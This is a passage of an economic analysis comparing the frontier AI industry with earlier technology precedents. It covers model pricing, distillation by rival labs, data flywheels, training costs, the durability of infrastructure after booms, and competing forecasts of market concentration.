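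AI also differs from launch in its prices. SpaceX is both the largest launcher and one of the cheapest, while the AI leaders charge the most. Taboga reports that a standard set of tests cost $5,631 to run with Claude Fable 5, $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $712 with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, at less than half of Fable 5's speed, possibly because Moonshot is short of chips. But GLM-5.2 was by far the fastest, so a follower does not need the leader's volume to offer quick, cheap service. Price is only a rough guide to cost, though, and the leaders may have wider profit margins.

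Rivals learn from the leader as well as from their own work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed roughly 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

Training on another model's answers has limits, which Taboga explains with a short formula. Suppose an imitator departs from the original's behaviour with probability *ε* at each step of a task. Over *T* steps, the chance of at least one departure is:

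1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵀ

If an imitator has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10 per cent over 100 steps but 63 per cent over 1,000. It has seen only the situations that the original model got into, so it may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. Leading developers also hide most of their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. But Kimi K3's strongest reported results were on long programming tasks and using software tools, the same skills that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted. Either copying works better than this calculation suggests, or Moonshot developed those skills in other ways. Both possibilities weaken the launch argument.

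Data from customers could give the leader a more lasting advantage. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a "flywheel" in which use produces data that improves the model and attracts more use. The outcome depends on the ratio between how strongly new data improves the model and how quickly that data loses its value. Above a certain threshold, the industry tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market most cheaply. The paper argues that AI has moved towards that threshold because developers now train models on people's reactions to their answers as well as on public text. The concern is reasonable, but so far companies with far fewer customers have still come within a few months of the leaders.

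### What sets AI apart from all three

Anyone who has a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, which was never true of a mainframe, a centrifuge or a rocket. If each parameter takes up one byte, Kimi K3 is a 2.8-terabyte file, small enough for a cheap hard drive. Running it takes costly chips and skilled staff, and Taboga thinks that only a small share of AI customers could turn a file of parameters into a working service. Even so, once a developer publishes a model, every capable company in the world can have it within days. In a review, Hatz notes that this has no nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips.

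Frontier AI is also still getting more expensive, whereas the largest costs in the other histories often came early. K-25 was a wartime project, and no later space programme has matched Apollo's cost in so short a time. In 2024, Belfield expected that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, in data centres drawing about 5 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, those data centres would cost about $190 billion. Advanced chips are the closest precedent for these rising costs, because the price of a new factory kept rising and most manufacturers dropped out. If training costs continue to rise at this rate, fewer companies will be able to afford to train frontier models, although more will be able to afford to train models at the level of earlier frontier ones.

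The most obvious difference between frontier AI and the precedents is speed. The average cost of reaching orbit took 65 years to fall 22-fold, or about 5 per cent a year. According to Mozilla, the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. That decline may not stay as steep, because DeepSeek raised its prices sharply in August 2026, the first such increase for an open model. IBM had years to adjust when customers began to leave, and a quarter of a century passed between the first atomic bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI developer that makes a bad choice can lose its lead before its next model is ready.

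Adoption across a whole economy may be much slower. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that a general-purpose technology may take four decades to affect national productivity. His example is late nineteenth-century machine tools. Britain, France and Germany were more advanced scientifically, but the United States gained most because it trained more mechanical engineers and connected them to industry. On that view, putting good AI models to use matters more than having the best one.

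Four decades may not be too long for AI, even though the open-weight share of Databricks's traffic quadrupled in four months. Changing a setting in a program that already uses AI is easy. Reorganising a hospital or a factory around AI is closer to what mainframe customers faced in 1991, and Bresnahan and Greenstein found that those customers put off the change for years.

### What the boom may leave behind

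Earlier infrastructure booms left behind things the public could use, even when investors lost their money. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, gives three examples and doubts that AI will do the same. After the American railway crash of 1873, ownership became so concentrated that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track by the early 1900s, but farmers could still ship grain on it for decades and kept much of the gain. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, while its power plants ran for another 40 or 50 years. Telephone and cable companies went bankrupt around 2000, and much of the internet still uses the optical fibre they left.

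Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips last one to three years before they wear out or newer ones make them uncompetitive. If the industry crashed in 2027, a data centre full of two-year-old chips would be nearly worthless to a newcomer. Only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough cash to keep replacing their chips.

Kshirsagar is also concerned about who would benefit if the boom succeeds. Railways charged by weight and distance, could not tell which farms were most profitable, and had no easy way to take up farming. Regulation later reinforced some of these limits. A company that sells AI can see which of its customers' products are doing well, charge more as they grow, and launch a competing product. It also supplies much of the reasoning in those products, whereas an ordinary cloud provider only hosts a customer's own program.

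Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. Servers do make up most of the cost of a data centre, but the building, cooling and grid connection last much longer, and a new owner could install newer chips. Kshirsagar describes Anthropic and OpenAI as junior partners of the cloud companies, which is harder to believe of Anthropic since its record share sale. Sellers also have difficulty capturing most of the benefit while the price of a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year.

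Kshirsagar thinks open-weight models are the best counterweight, and wants governments to support them with public computing power and rules that let competing products work together. Published models could also survive a crash, because a file of parameters, unlike a chip, does not wear out, and anyone could keep using it after its developer went bankrupt. It would slowly go out of date, though, unless somebody still had the money to train a successor.

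### Who expects concentration and who expects spread

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is the most pessimistic source, arguing that companies and states are gaining power through AI infrastructure that will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". It cites the cost of training and advantages in data and computing that reinforce each other. This argument was stronger in 2025, before several Chinese companies with small budgets came within months of the leaders. The warning about computing power holds up better, because those companies still struggle to get the chips they need.

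At the other extreme, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI will end up like the electricity grid, with several suppliers, prices close to cost and most of the benefit going to users. It cites OpenAI's decision to publish open-weight models in August 2025 as a sign that even the leading closed developer had accepted this. Taboga sees the same decision as a defence. A company that controls distribution can give away one part of a product and earn money on the rest. Microsoft, for example, was hostile to Linux, a free operating system, when free software threatened its business in the 1990s, but it later sold Linux on its own cloud service.

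Taboga therefore expects profits to move around the industry without disappearing. The companies most at risk are those that sell a good model and little else, which may be why Z.ai's shares fell much more than Alibaba's when Kimi K3 came out.

Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, also expects a split in which closed developers remain an oligopoly, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the most prominent new companies of the boom, while open models create more total value, shared among many firms. Lambert thinks makers of open models may eventually stop chasing the leaders' test scores, either because they can no longer afford the research or because customers want something cheaper and more specialised. Minicomputer makers prospered similarly for two decades by building machines for laboratories and factories that IBM did not serve, until microprocessors undercut them too.
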